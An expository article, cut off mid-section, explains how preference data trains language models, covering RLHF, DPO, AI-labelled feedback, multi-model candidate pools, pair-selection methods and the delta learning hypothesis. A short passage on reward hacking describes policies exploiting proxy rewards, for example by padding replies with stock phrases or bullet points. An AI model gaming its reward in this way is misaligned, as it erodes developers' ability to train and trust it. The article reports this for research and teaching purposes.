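# Committee-based and multi-teacher preference data for aligning language models

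## How preference data trains a language model, and where several models can enter

A language model gets its basic abilities from learning to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. That training does not by itself produce a usable assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a model that continues "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?" instead of answering. Developers therefore train the model further, and much of this later training uses preference data, which records that one response to a prompt is better than another. The basic unit is the preference pair, a prompt with two responses, the better one labeled "chosen" and the worse one "rejected".

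In the simplest arrangement, one model writes two responses to a prompt, a person picks the better one, and a second model learns to predict such picks. Committee-based and multi-teacher methods add more models. A pool of models may write the responses, a panel of models may pick the better one, or several specialist models may each teach the same student. The effect of adding models depends on where they enter the standard procedure.

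### Standard RLHF, step by step

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, called the policy, to score well on a reward model that has learned from human comparisons. Much later work builds on the version OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI first hired about 40 contractors to write good responses to prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those responses. This supervised stage covered roughly 13,000 prompts and produced a starting policy.

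Written examples are slow to produce, and for qualities such as tone or politeness no single answer is correct. People often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026). Comparisons also carry information about what a model should avoid. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) tested whether that information helps. Learning from preferences did much better than imitation where answers fall along a scale of quality, as summaries do, but there was little difference where an answer either passes or fails, as with code that must run.

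To collect comparisons, Ouyang and colleagues took about 33,000 prompts and had a labeller rank between four and nine responses to each. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a different person would have reversed roughly one label in four.

The reward model then has to turn these verdicts into scores. It is usually a language model with its final layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. The link between scores and verdicts is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

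$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response (the winner), $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser), and $r(x,y)$ the score of response $y$. The symbol $\succ$ means "beats". The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability.

In a real pair of responses printed by Liu and colleagues, a user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that the user should check a current source, and the user prefers GPT-4's response. If a reward model scores GPT-4's response at 2.0 and the other at 0.5, the difference is 1.5. Since $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, the reward model predicts an 82% chance that a person will choose GPT-4's response. Adding 10 to both scores would not change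 the prediction, because only the difference between scores for responses to the same prompt matters.

To fit the reward model, developers minimise this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the dataset $D$ of preference pairs. In the example the loss is $-\log 0.82$, or about 0.20. With the two scores swapped, the predicted probability would be 0.18 and the loss about 1.70, so training adjusts the model much more for a pair scored in the wrong order than for one scored in the right order. The formula has no term for who wrote the two responses or who compared them, so other models can do either job without any change to the mathematics.

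In the last step the policy writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

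The policy $\pi_\theta$ has adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it writes $y$ in reply to $x$. This formula uses only the prompts from $D$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from before this step. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's and equals zero when the two are identical. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily the formula penalizes this divergence.

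The training code subtracts $\beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ from the score of each response. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that scores 2.0, and that the policy now writes about 150 times as often as the reference model would, has a log ratio of 5 and a final reward of 1.5. A response that scores 3.0 but has a log ratio of 20 ends up with a lower reward, 1.0, despite its higher score. Liu and colleagues warn that without such a penalty, the policy can drift far from where it began and exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

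Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and they preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues note that the cycle can be repeated by collecting new comparisons of the latest policy's responses and using them to train a new reward model and then a new policy. Most of their comparisons were of responses from supervised models, and some were of responses from policies already trained with PPO. So even the standard method used several versions of a model, though all of them descended from GPT-3.

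### Training on the pairs directly

Running RLHF means keeping several large models in memory and generating text throughout training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. They started from a known result, that the policy which maximises the objective above has the form

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

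In words, the best policy takes the reference model's probability for each response and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which makes it very expensive to estimate. But it depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry subtracts the reward of one response from the reward of another to the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy and the reference model:

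$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad h(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

This is direct preference optimization (DPO). The log ratio $h$ measures how much more likely a response is under the policy than under the reference model, and the other symbols are defined as before. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both log ratios are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69. If training raises the log ratio of the chosen response to 4 and lowers that of the rejected one to −6, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the scaled difference is 1, the modeled probability of preferring the chosen response is about 0.73, and the loss falls to about 0.31.

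Log ratios of −2 and −12 would give the same loss. DPO rewards a wider gap between the two log ratios, whether or not the chosen response became more likely. According to Lambert, the probabilities of both responses often fall in practice, and the rejected one's falls further. The lost probability goes to other responses, possibly ones that are not in the data.

DPO removes the separate reward model and the sampling during training. It keeps the preference pairs, the Bradley-Terry assumption and the reference model, and uses the log ratios between the policy's and the reference model's probabilities as an implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues reported results at least as good as PPO's with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Later comparisons, which Lambert reviews, found that DPO performed slightly worse than reinforcement learning, but it remains widely used because it is simple. Lambert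 advises most people to start with DPO when using pairs that models have written and labelled.

### A model in place of the human labeller

If a language model can pick the better of two responses, its picks can fill the same dataset without changing the rest of the pipeline. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) did this at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI* and coined the term "RL from AI feedback" (RLAIF). They first had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful responses in a supervised stage. The resulting model then wrote two responses to each of many prompts designed to provoke harmful behaviour. A feedback model received the prompt, both responses and one principle, drawn at random from a list of 16, as a multiple-choice question. Its probabilities for options A and B became the label, so a label could record a 70–30 preference instead of only which response was better.

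This produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues added 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained one reward model on the mixture, and ran reinforcement learning as before. People still wrote the principles and judged helpfulness, and the method still used a reward model. Drawing principles at random made the reward model more robust than using a single fixed principle did. This was an early, mild form of pooled opinion, though one model supplied all the opinions.

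The experiment could not show how AI labels compare with human ones because its reward model had learned from both. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google made that comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They trained one reward model on human labels and another on labels from a large language model, then trained a policy against each. The order of the two responses affected the labeling model's preferences, especially when the model was small, so they ran it on each pair in both orders and averaged the results. Human evaluators then compared the policies with a baseline that had only supervised training.

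For summaries, evaluators preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the baseline 71% of the time, and preferred the policy trained on human labels to the baseline 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the rates were 63% and 64%. When evaluators compared the two policies directly, they did not significantly prefer either. The policy trained on AI labels gave harmless responses 88% of the time, compared with 76% for the policy trained on human labels. These tasks are fairly narrow. Lambert notes that on broader sets of tests, which include some reasoning, the best results so far come from having people label the hard cases and a model label the rest.

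Lee and colleagues also tested direct-RLAIF, which has no reward model. Instead, a language model rates each new response from 1 to 10 during training, and the rating serves as the reward. On summaries, the resulting policy beat the supervised baseline 74% of the time. It also won 60% of comparisons with a policy whose reward model had learned from a labeller of the same size. Direct-RLAIF avoids a problem with reward models, which are trained on the early policy's responses and so become less suited to judging the policy's responses as they change.

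The labeller can be small. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) trained a model with only 125 million parameters on human-labelled pairs and used its implicit DPO reward to label the remaining pairs. Policies trained on these labels matched or beat policies trained on human labels for the same pairs. But another reward model and GPT-4 scored the policies, so this is weaker evidence than a test with human evaluators.

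Much of the appeal of AI labels is their low cost. Lambert puts one human preference label at a dollar or more in 2026, and an AI label at under a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise and more bias. If a judge favors long answers, or answers in its own style, that bias affects every pair in the dataset, and collecting more labels from the same judge does not average it out. The main reason to use several judges is to reduce this bias, which works only if they do not all share it.

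### On-policy data and reward hacking

On-policy data are responses written by the model in training, and off-policy data are responses written by other models. The same pair can therefore be on-policy for one model and off-policy for another. UltraFeedback, a public dataset with responses from 17 models, is off-policy for almost any model trained on it. On-policy data can also become more off-policy during training, as the model's responses change. RLHF with PPO generates new responses throughout training, whereas ordinary DPO uses a fixed set. To reduce the mismatch when the data come from other models, Rafailov and colleagues suggested first training the reference model to imitate the chosen responses, which brings it closer to the text it will score.

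Reward hacking means raising the measured score without improving what the score is meant to measure. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe it as a gap between the true reward that developers want and the proxy reward that training optimises. The proxy is explicit in PPO, where it is the reward model's score, and implicit in DPO's preference pairs, but a policy can exploit it in either case. If the chosen responses in those pairs are longer or contain more bullet points, the policy may learn little beyond writing longer responses or adding bullet points.

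When Bai and colleagues trained their model too long, it began to attach stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its replies to most hostile prompts. Lambert describes another Anthropic experiment, in which researchers split a preference dataset in half and trained a separate reward model on each part. When they trained a policy against one reward model, its gains stopped carrying over to the other at around 150,000 training samples.

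### Where several models can enter

Several models can enter this process at five places, and the methods differ in who judges, what people still do and what happens to the reward model. The first is writing candidate responses. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), 30 models from 12 families respond to each prompt, and a single judge compares two of the responses. The second is labelling, where a panel replaces the single judge, as in Mixture of Agents Alignment. The third is debate before labelling, in which models argue about a response or an answer. In the fourth, a committee whose members change every round supplies the responses, as in Apple's "model committee". The fifth uses no preference pairs. Specialist teachers, each strong in a field such as mathematics or code, assign probabilities to every token that the student writes, and training moves the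 student's probabilities towards theirs.

| Where the models enter | Who judges | What people still do | What happens to the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing candidates | A person or a single judge; nobody, if the method assumes that the stronger model's response is better | Choose the prompts, and in some methods label the pairs | Learns from the pairs, or drops out if DPO follows; Melikidze and colleagues retrain one after each batch |
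| Labelling pairs | A panel, whose verdicts combine into one label or score | Write the criteria | Learns from the panel's labels; drops out if DPO follows or if the panel's score is itself the reward |
| Debating | A judge that reads the arguments, or the debaters by agreement | Set the questions and the rules | Learns from the resulting pairs, or drops out if DPO follows |
| Supplying a renewed committee | People, in Apple's version | Compare responses in every round | Stays, and learns from the new comparisons each round |
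| Scoring tokens | The specialist teachers, through their token probabilities | Choose the specialists and their training tasks | Not needed for this step, though one may have helped to train the teachers |

The number of models that take part and the use of a reward model are separate choices. Token scoring uses several teachers instead of a reward model, as does a panel whose scores serve directly as the reward (direct-RLAIF with more judges), but Apple's committee does not. Someone with one model and one human labeller can also drop the reward model by using DPO, and using thirty models doesn't require dropping it.

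A reward model can also help select preference pairs before the policy's training begins. Melikidze and colleagues use one to decide which two of the 30 responses to send to the judge. It estimates the quality of each response and the uncertainty of that estimate, and each new batch of labels improves the estimates. Wang and colleagues build some of their datasets by collecting responses from up to 11 models and using a reward model to pick the best as the chosen response and the worst as the rejected one. In both projects, DPO can then train the policy on the selected pairs without using a reward model during training.

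## Drawing candidate responses from a pool of models

The easiest way to add models is to have them write the responses at the start, because the rest of the training can stay the same. Most open work of this kind adapts a recipe called UltraFeedback. Melikidze and colleagues report that data made in this style helped train several well-known open models, including Zephyr, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2.

### The UltraFeedback recipe

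Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and assembled a pool of 17 models, from GPT-4 and Google's Bard down to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. For each prompt, four randomly chosen models wrote one response each, about 256,000 in total. Each model received a system prompt stressing one quality, such as honesty or helpfulness, so that the same model would not always answer the same way.

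The pool deliberately includes large and small models from the same family. If all the good responses came from GPT-4 and all the bad ones from Alpaca, a model could learn to recognise GPT-4's style without learning what makes a response good. The pool includes LLaMA 2 Chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, so responses in a similar style vary in quality, and style alone is a weaker predictor of quality.

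GPT-4 then rated every response from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It had a written description of what each score means, saw all four responses at once, and had to give a reason for each score. To make pairs for DPO, developers usually average each response's four ratings, take the response with the highest average as the chosen one, and pick the rejected one at random from the other three. If the averages are 4.5, 4.25, 3.5 and 2.0, the gap within the pair is equally likely to be 0.25, 1.0 or 2.5, so a third of the time GPT-4 rated the two responses almost equally.

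GPT-4 alone judges the responses from all seventeen models. Adding models to the pool does not correct GPT-4's biases, and because GPT-4 was also in the pool, it sometimes scored its own responses. Cui and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of three students on 400 pairs. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time. This was slightly more often than the students agreed with one another, which is a fairly low bar. It agreed with the students' majority verdict 68.6% of the time. Random guessing would score 33%, because ties counted as a third option.

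Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback and other public preference data, then used PPO to train a 13-billion-parameter policy against it. The policy's average win rate on three chat benchmarks rose from 52.9% to 69.7%. GPT-4 judged these benchmarks and had also supplied training labels. On a sample of 266 comparisons, human majorities gave the policy an average win rate of 64.3%, close to GPT-4's 67.3%, but the two differed widely on individual benchmarks. On one, the win rate was 61.0% according to GPT-4 and 46.3% according to people. On another, the human figure was 11 points higher than GPT-4's.

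### Adding the trained model's own responses

Tülu 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained with most of this recipe. Its developers kept the four criteria and the rule for forming pairs, but updated the pool with newer models and replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o as the judge. Their main change was to include responses from the model being trained, so that for some prompts one response came from Tülu's own supervised version and the other from the pool. An early version of the dataset had 96,911 pairs written entirely by other models and 19,444 that included one of Tülu's own responses.

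The developers then varied one factor at a time and trained with DPO. On the same prompts, data that included Tülu's own responses gave better average results than data written only by other models. One plausible reason is that a preference between two other models' responses may depend on a mistake Tülu would never make, while a pair that includes Tülu's own response shows where its current behavior falls short.

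The strength of the models that write the responses also seems to matter. The final Tülu mix beat the original UltraFeedback data by 1.8 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and by 3.3 points for the 70-billion one. The developers suspect that the larger model had less to learn from UltraFeedback because most of the models that wrote its responses were weaker. The final mix also had many more prompts, though, which may explain some of the gain. A more controlled comparison kept the prompts of three existing datasets, including UltraFeedback, and produced new responses and labels. The new versions worked better than the originals, but the judge had changed along with the response models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

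Two other changes made little difference. Making more pairs from the same four responses, which took UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000, gave about the same average result and slightly lower scores on some tests. With five different judges, from Llama 3.1 70B to GPT-4o, average scores ranged only from 56.6 to 57.3. But when Melikidze and colleagues used a specialised reward model that had beaten their own judge on a standard test of reward models, the policies trained on its labels were much worse.

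### Choosing which two of thirty responses to compare

UltraFeedback and Tülu 3 randomly choose which models write the responses, and many of the resulting pairs contain two responses of nearly equal quality. ActiveUltraFeedback, by Melikidze and colleagues, instead uses its reward model to choose which two of the 30 responses go to the judge. Its pool contains models ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters.

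A frozen language model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, and 20 small neural networks each compute a score from it. The average of the 20 scores is the estimate $r$, and their standard deviation $s$ is the uncertainty. The networks start from different random settings, and a penalty keeps them near those settings early in training. They therefore tend to agree on responses like those in the data so far and disagree on unfamiliar ones. Each response gets a lower bound $\underline{r} = r - c\,s$ and an upper bound $\overline{r} = r + c\,s$, where $c$ is 1 or 2.

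Melikidze and colleagues propose two rules for picking a pair from these bounds:

- Double Reversed Thompson Sampling (DRTS) draws a random number between the two bounds of every response and takes the response with the highest number. It then draws a fresh set of numbers and takes the response with the lowest. If both rounds land on the same response, it repeats the second.
- DeltaUCB involves no chance. It picks the responses $j$ and $k$ for which $\sigma(\overline{r}_j - \underline{r}_k)$ is largest, where $\sigma$ is the Bradley-Terry function from the previous section. In other words, it looks for the biggest quality gap that the estimates still allow.

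Here is a small example with four responses, invented scores and $c = 1$:

| Response | Estimate $r$ | Uncertainty $s$ | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| B | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| C | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| D | −0.2 | 1.0 | −1.2 | 0.8 |

DeltaUCB picks B and D. The highest upper bound is B's 2.5 and the lowest lower bound is D's −1.2, so the gap could be as large as 3.7, and $\sigma(3.7)$ is about 0.98. A and C have the largest gap between their estimates, 2.5, but the reward model's uncertainty about both is already fairly low.

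Suppose the first round of draws in DRTS gives A 1.9, B 1.4, C −0.6 and D 0.3. DRTS selects A because it has the highest draw. The second round gives A 2.1, B 0.9, C −0.7 and D −0.4, so DRTS pairs A with C, which has the lowest draw. Other draws could have selected B instead of A, or D instead of C, but with these bounds DRTS always pairs one of the two strong responses with one of the two weak ones.

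Older selection rules produce different pairs from the same numbers. Double Thompson Sampling, designed to find the best option with few comparisons, takes the highest number in both rounds and selects A and B. InfoMax, which looks for the comparison with the least certain outcome, selects C and D.

The judge, Qwen3-235B, then scores the two selected responses on UltraFeedback's four criteria, and the one with the higher average becomes the chosen response. Each criterion's score is an average of the scores 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, which separates responses that would otherwise tie. Asking the judge to reason first made the labels worse because it then usually put all its probability on a single score, and ties returned. The reward model retrains after every 64 prompts.

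### What selection gains

To compare the rules, Melikidze and colleagues used each one to build a dataset from the UltraFeedback prompts, then trained Tülu 3's supervised 8-billion-parameter model on each dataset with DPO. They tested the trained models on four benchmarks, which cover school mathematics, exact instruction following, truthfulness, and chat (AlpacaEval 2, where a model judges the responses). They also trained a reward model on each dataset and tested it on RewardBench 2. The table gives gains in percentage points over the starting model, which averaged 50.6 on the four benchmarks and scored 29.0 on RewardBench 2.

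| How the pair is picked | Responses the judge must score per prompt | Average quality gap, in points on the 1–5 scale | Gain in the policy after DPO | Gain in the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| UltraFeedback's rule | 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| Best against worst of 30 | 30 | 3.3 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Always Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 0 | 1.6 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
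| Double Thompson Sampling | 2 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| DRTS | 2 | 2.8 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 2.6 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

A large score gap between the chosen and rejected responses helps the policy much more than excellent responses do. Double Thompson Sampling found very good chosen responses, averaging 4.86, but paired them with responses that averaged 4.58, and the policy learned little. DRTS and DeltaUCB came close to the gap between the best and worst of 30 responses, while the judge scored only two responses.

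The fixed Qwen pair produced the best DPO results and required no judging. It follows the delta learning hypothesis, which holds that the difference between two responses matters more than the quality of either one. But the same data produced a poor reward model, and the pair lost its lead under IPO and SimPO, two other algorithms that learn directly from preference pairs. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, because the data always compares the same two models.

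Selection also reduces the number of labels needed. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs picked by DRTS or DeltaUCB did better than policies trained on 60,000 pairs picked at random or by UltraFeedback's rule. The claim of equal or better results with one-sixth of the data comes from this comparison and holds for DPO. Reward models improved more slowly and needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full original dataset.

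The gains in the table should be discounted somewhat. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five random seeds, the policy's average gain fell to 11.4 points for DRTS and 10.1 for DeltaUCB, still more than twice the gain from random pairs. The reward model's average gain fell to 27.7 and 28.2 points, about what random pairs achieved in their single run, so the evidence that either method trains better reward models than random pairs do is weak. AlpacaEval 2 also accounts for much of the improvement in the policies. Without it, the gains in the table average 8.3 points for DRTS and 3.6 for random pairs. Under SimPO, UltraFeedback's rule did as well as DRTS once it had the full dataset.

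The method also doesn't reduce the compute needed to generate responses. All 30 models answered every prompt, which took an estimated 600 GPU hours, and scoring every response for the experiments took another 600. In normal use the judge would score only two of every 30 responses, so generating them would take far more compute than scoring.

A smaller pool would reduce that cost and could keep most of the gain if it included some weak models. When Melikidze and colleagues tested pools with DRTS, the full pool gave a gain of 11.2 points, the five largest and five smallest models together gave 9.0, and the 15 smallest gave 7.3. The 15 largest models gave only 1.7, which was about the worst result of any pool tested. Strong models' responses tend to score close to the maximum, so a pool of only strong models offers no large score gaps.

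As in UltraFeedback, the judge also generated some of the responses, which is a weakness. Qwen3-235B judged every pair, and it and seven other Qwen models were among the 30 that generated responses. If it favours responses that resemble its own, that preference affects all the data, and the selection rules will preferentially select pairs that show it, because their reward model is trained on the same labels.

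### Several candidates from one model

The candidate responses can all come from one model. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of open Japanese models trained with preference data of this kind. For each prompt, the developers sampled four responses from the supervised version of the model they were about to train, so the data were entirely on-policy. A single judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored most responses from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one.

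A single model's responses often have similar scores, so the developers filtered heavily. They kept a helpfulness pair only if the better response scored above 6 and beat the worse one by at least 2 points. They also dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to keep the model from learning to prefer longer responses. About 155,000 pairs remained for the 8-billion-parameter model and 144,000 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

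The project makes training data only with models under open-source licences, so many models, including OpenAI's proprietary GPT models, Claude and Llama, could not have joined a pool anyway. UltraFeedback's pool contained GPT-4 and several Llama models. Using one writer may also avoid some of the safety problems of mixing sources, which a later section covers. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, was still not independent. It had written most of the reasoning and answers in the supervised training data, so it was grading models that had learned to imitate it.

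### Whether a pool supplies different answers

A pool with both strong and weak models reliably produces good and bad responses, but it is less clear whether it also produces different ideas. Jiang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Artificial Hivemind* that language models repeat themselves and that different models give similar responses. In their best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the responses seemed to form two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver.

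Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, rechecked Jiang and colleagues' evidence of convergence using responses from 43 of the original models. Much of that evidence relies on a similarity score between texts, where 1 means that a program represents them identically. Jiang and colleagues treated scores above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, and 61.2% of their pairs scored above 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Their baseline was pairs of responses to unrelated prompts, which typically score about 0.11. But sensible answers to the same question share a topic and vocabulary, so Schaeffer and colleagues looked at responses to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. Of those pairs, 20% to 32% also scored above 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but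 less than the first comparison implied.

The time metaphors formed essentially one cluster rather than two, with 90.2% of the responses using a river and only 3.3% using weaving. Four responses drawn at random from that pool, as in UltraFeedback, would all include a river about two times in three. This is close to a worst case, because time was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested. There is also no reliable human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a group of human writers might produce a similar mix.

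*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026), a study at Meta, compared the values expressed in models' responses with those people prefer. It surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose among responses to everyday prompts. The researchers had selected some of these responses to express opposing values (traditional against secular, and security against self-expression). People's choices varied widely within every country. When 21 models answered the same prompts in English, almost all of their responses leaned secular and self-expressive, a range that covered only 41% of the participants' preferences.

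The source of candidate responses matters because annotators can only choose among the responses they are shown. Zhang and colleagues tested its effect using prompts from PRISM, an existing preference dataset. They made three versions of the data: one with responses sampled separately from a single Llama model, one with PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and one in which the Llama model wrote four responses at once after the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." A GPT-4o judge then labelled pairs of responses as someone with a given set of values would, and the researchers tried to train models towards those values.

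Fine-tuning on separately sampled responses barely increased how much the models expressed the target values, whether the responses came from one model or 21. Models fine-tuned on sets of four responses written together won about 70% to 90% of comparisons with the original models. The same judge labelled the data and scored the results, which could inflate the win rates, but this was true of all three versions, so it can't easily explain the difference between them.

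These results are consistent with those of Melikidze and colleagues, because the two studies needed different kinds of variety. A pool of 30 models gives a judge better and worse answers to compare, which is enough to teach general quality. But if the models share a default outlook, most of those answers will express the same view. Adding more models does little to vary the views, because each model writes independently of the others. A model that writes all four responses together can make each one differ from the last.

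Prompting also has limits. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their metaphor prompts, such as asking the model to avoid clichés. Among the responses the researchers could classify, the strongest rewordings cut the share using the most common idea from 48% to about 35%, but they did not significantly raise the number of distinct ideas. Zhang and colleagues still judged prompting good enough to build a public dataset, Community Alignment, in which 3,603 people made 233,319 comparisons. In the first turn of each conversation, participants chose among four responses, three that a model had written together to be different and one ordinary response from Llama.

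## Pairing a stronger model's response with a weaker model's

ActiveUltraFeedback looks for pairs of responses with a large quality gap and then has a judge label them. A cheaper method needs no judge. It has two models of unequal strength, usually a large and a small one from the same family, answer every prompt, then labels the stronger model's response as chosen and the weaker model's as rejected. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that this can work even when both models are weaker than the student.

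### The delta learning hypothesis

Let $\mu(x,y)$ be the quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $M$ be the model to improve. The delta learning hypothesis holds that there are natural preference pairs, with $\mu(x,y_w) > \mu(x,y_l)$, that meet two conditions:

1. The chosen response is no better than what $M$ can already write, so training $M$ to imitate it makes $M$ worse or at best doesn't help.
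2. Preference training on the pair, for example with DPO, raises $M$ above the quality of the chosen response.

Training a model to imitate examples pulls it towards their level, whereas a preference pair shows the model a difference between worse and better, from which a strong model may be able to learn to outperform both examples. The hypothesis is only that such pairs exist, and most of the disagreement since has been about which pairs work.

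Geng and colleagues first tested the idea on a toy measure of quality, the number of section headings in bold. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 per response before training.

| Training method | Headings in the training responses | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 9 | 24.6 |
| Imitation | 3 | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 in the chosen, 2 in the rejected | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 in the chosen, 3 in the rejected | 1.1 |
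| DPO | 3 in both | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate responses with three headings reduced the number of headings it produced, as the first condition requires. Training it to prefer three headings over two raised the number far beyond anything in the data. The last two rows show that the increase came from the gap between the paired responses and not from DPO in general. The result is also a warning, because the model learned to turn nearly every word into a heading from pairs that favored more headings without indicating how many were enough.

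In a second experiment, which used ordinary responses, Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model rated close to or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, then trained two Llama models on the rest. Imitating the chosen responses lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it slightly, to 64.5. For the 3-billion-parameter model, imitation lowered the average from 57.8 to 54.0, while DPO raised it slightly, to 59.0.

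### Matching Tülu 3's preference data

The main experiment started from Tülu 3's supervised 8-billion-parameter model and reused the prompts from Tülu 3's preference data, about 265,000 after removing duplicates. Tülu 3's pipeline had used responses from much larger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgements. Geng and colleagues replaced both with two small models. When a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses, generating the data took about 6% of the original computation.

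| Preference data | Average of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Student's average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (the supervised model) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's original data | – | 63.0 |

On average across 11 benchmarks, the best weak pair matched the original data. It also matched OLMo 2's preference data when the student was OLMo 2's supervised 7-billion-parameter model (55.0 against 54.8).

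A teacher with a low average score can still be strong in one subject. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 on the mathematics benchmark MATH, about twice the student's 31.2, so the student's rise to 42.6 doesn't show that it learned from a weaker teacher. The table has clearer evidence from benchmarks where the teacher scored below the student. The 1.5B Qwen model scored 66.2 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and training on its pairs raised the student's score from 76.0 to 79.8. On IFEval, which tests exact instruction following, the same teacher scored 44.2, and the student improved from 71.3 to 72.5.

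### Why the difference between two poor teachers can help

Geng and colleagues proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. A model multiplies them by its weights $\theta$, adds the results, and answers 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. An ideal set of weights $\theta^*$ defines the correct answers.

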